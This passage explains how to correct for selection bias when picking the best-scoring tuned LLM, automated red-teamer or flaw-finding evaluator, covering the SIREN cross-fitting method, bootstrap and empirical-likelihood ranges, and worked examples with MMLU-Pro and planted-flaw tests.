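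The leaderboard correction doesn't account for developers adjusting their models to do well on the benchmark's own tasks. The same problem arises with an automated red-teamer if its developers tried hundreds of prompts on the test systems and kept the one that found the most flaws. Resampling those systems can't show how well the chosen prompt works on other systems.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that evaluations should measure the whole procedure of tuning a system and then using it on new tasks. After tuning, their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of the best versions and takes a set of tasks that were not used in tuning. It splits these tasks in half ten times, each time using one half to decide how much weight each version gets and the other half to score the versions. The final estimate is the average over the ten splits.

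Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 language models, two tuning methods and four tuning budgets on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They compared it with the common practice of reporting the best version's score on the same tasks used to select it. Depending on the subject and tuning method, those scores averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value calculated from many more splits. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference.

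These figures probably exaggerate the effect of reusing the tasks. The reference uses SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal. A version that answers 35% of questions correctly gets only about 5% more weight than one that answers 30%. The winner may therefore beat the reference because it really is better than the rest of the shortlist, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps can include such differences. They also repeatedly chose one winner on half of the tasks and scored it on the other half. The scores averaged only 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they chose and scored on the same tasks, which suggests that reusing the tasks inflated the winner's score by less than a point.

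The difference between the two rules can change a decision. Yi-1.5 answered 19.6% of the mathematics questions correctly with its default instructions. At one tuning budget, SIREN estimated 19.3% for the tuned system, which suggested that tuning was useless. The best version, however, scored 21.4% on the shared tasks, and 21.1% when Zhang and colleagues repeatedly chose a winner on one half of the tasks and scored it on the other. Tuning therefore probably helps a company that will use the best version, but not one that picks almost at random from the shortlist. The test should use the same selection rule that the company will use.

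### Matching the correction to the decision

Berman and colleagues show that no correction is best for every purpose. They simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants in total, and measured the gap between the options with *Cohen's d*, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation of individual results. For evaluators looking for planted flaws, detection rates of 60% and 50% give a d of about 0.2, and rates of 90% and 57% give about 0.8. The table lists the method they recommend for each purpose.

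| True gap | Estimating the winner's own skill | Estimating the best skill in the field | Choosing whom to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Doesn't matter |
| Small to moderate (0.2–0.5) | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Raw scores |
| Large (0.8) | No correction | No correction | Raw scores |

These recommendations concern bias, which is average error in one direction. Someone who wants the smallest typical error may prefer another method, because every correction is an estimate and adds noise. With a moderate gap, the uncorrected score or a shrunken one often had a smaller squared error than cross-fitting. The added noise can also make it harder to show that a new evaluator is better than the current one, even if the skill estimate is less biased.

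A company can still use raw scores to choose between candidates whose records are equally noisy. But it needs a corrected estimate to predict how many flaws the new evaluator will catch and to decide how much other testing to pay for.

In practice, nobody knows the true gap, and luck tends to enlarge the observed gap. An organiser who sees a moderate lead in a short test shouldn't assume that the bottom row of the table applies. A lead of several standard errors is much safer evidence of a clear winner.

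Plausible ranges need particular care when results are either right or wrong, as with planted flaws. In small samples of such results, the ranges from sample splitting and the hybrid method contained the true value less often than they should have. Berman and colleagues propose an alternative based on *empirical likelihood*, which doesn't assume normally distributed results, and its ranges contained the true value about as often as intended.

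### From dozens of tasks to a single find

Most of these methods would work for evaluators with dozens of comparable tasks. Suppose ten evaluators examine the same 60 systems, each with one planted flaw. The leader finds 48 flaws, or 80%, and the runner-up finds 45, or 75%. The 5-point lead is about one standard error of the leader's score. If the evaluators' luck is independent, the conditional correction puts the leader's skill at about 78%, with a plausible range of roughly 60% to 90%.

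The bootstrap is probably a better choice if the organiser has kept every result, because the evaluators' luck may not be independent when they examine the same systems. The organiser would draw 39 of the 60 systems each time and keep all ten evaluators' results on each. Forecasting tournaments can use the same method, but questions that depend on the same event should stay together. The organiser could also split the systems in half, though 30 systems are few for choosing between ten people.

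None of these methods can correct an estimate based on a record of one celebrated find and an unknown number of attempts. Conditional correction requires the rivals' scores and the size of the noise. The hybrid and zoom methods also require a list of the candidates who might have won. A bootstrap would be misleading, because resampling a record with one success and no listed failures always produces a success, so the estimated inflation would be zero.

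A company impressed by a find can test the finder on 50 new planted flaws. The result will have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, but it won't need a correction for selection if the company commits to using it whatever the score. If the company instead tests 20 celebrated finders and hires the one with the highest score, the winner's curse returns. Even if all 20 had a true detection rate of 60%, the highest score would probably be about 73%.
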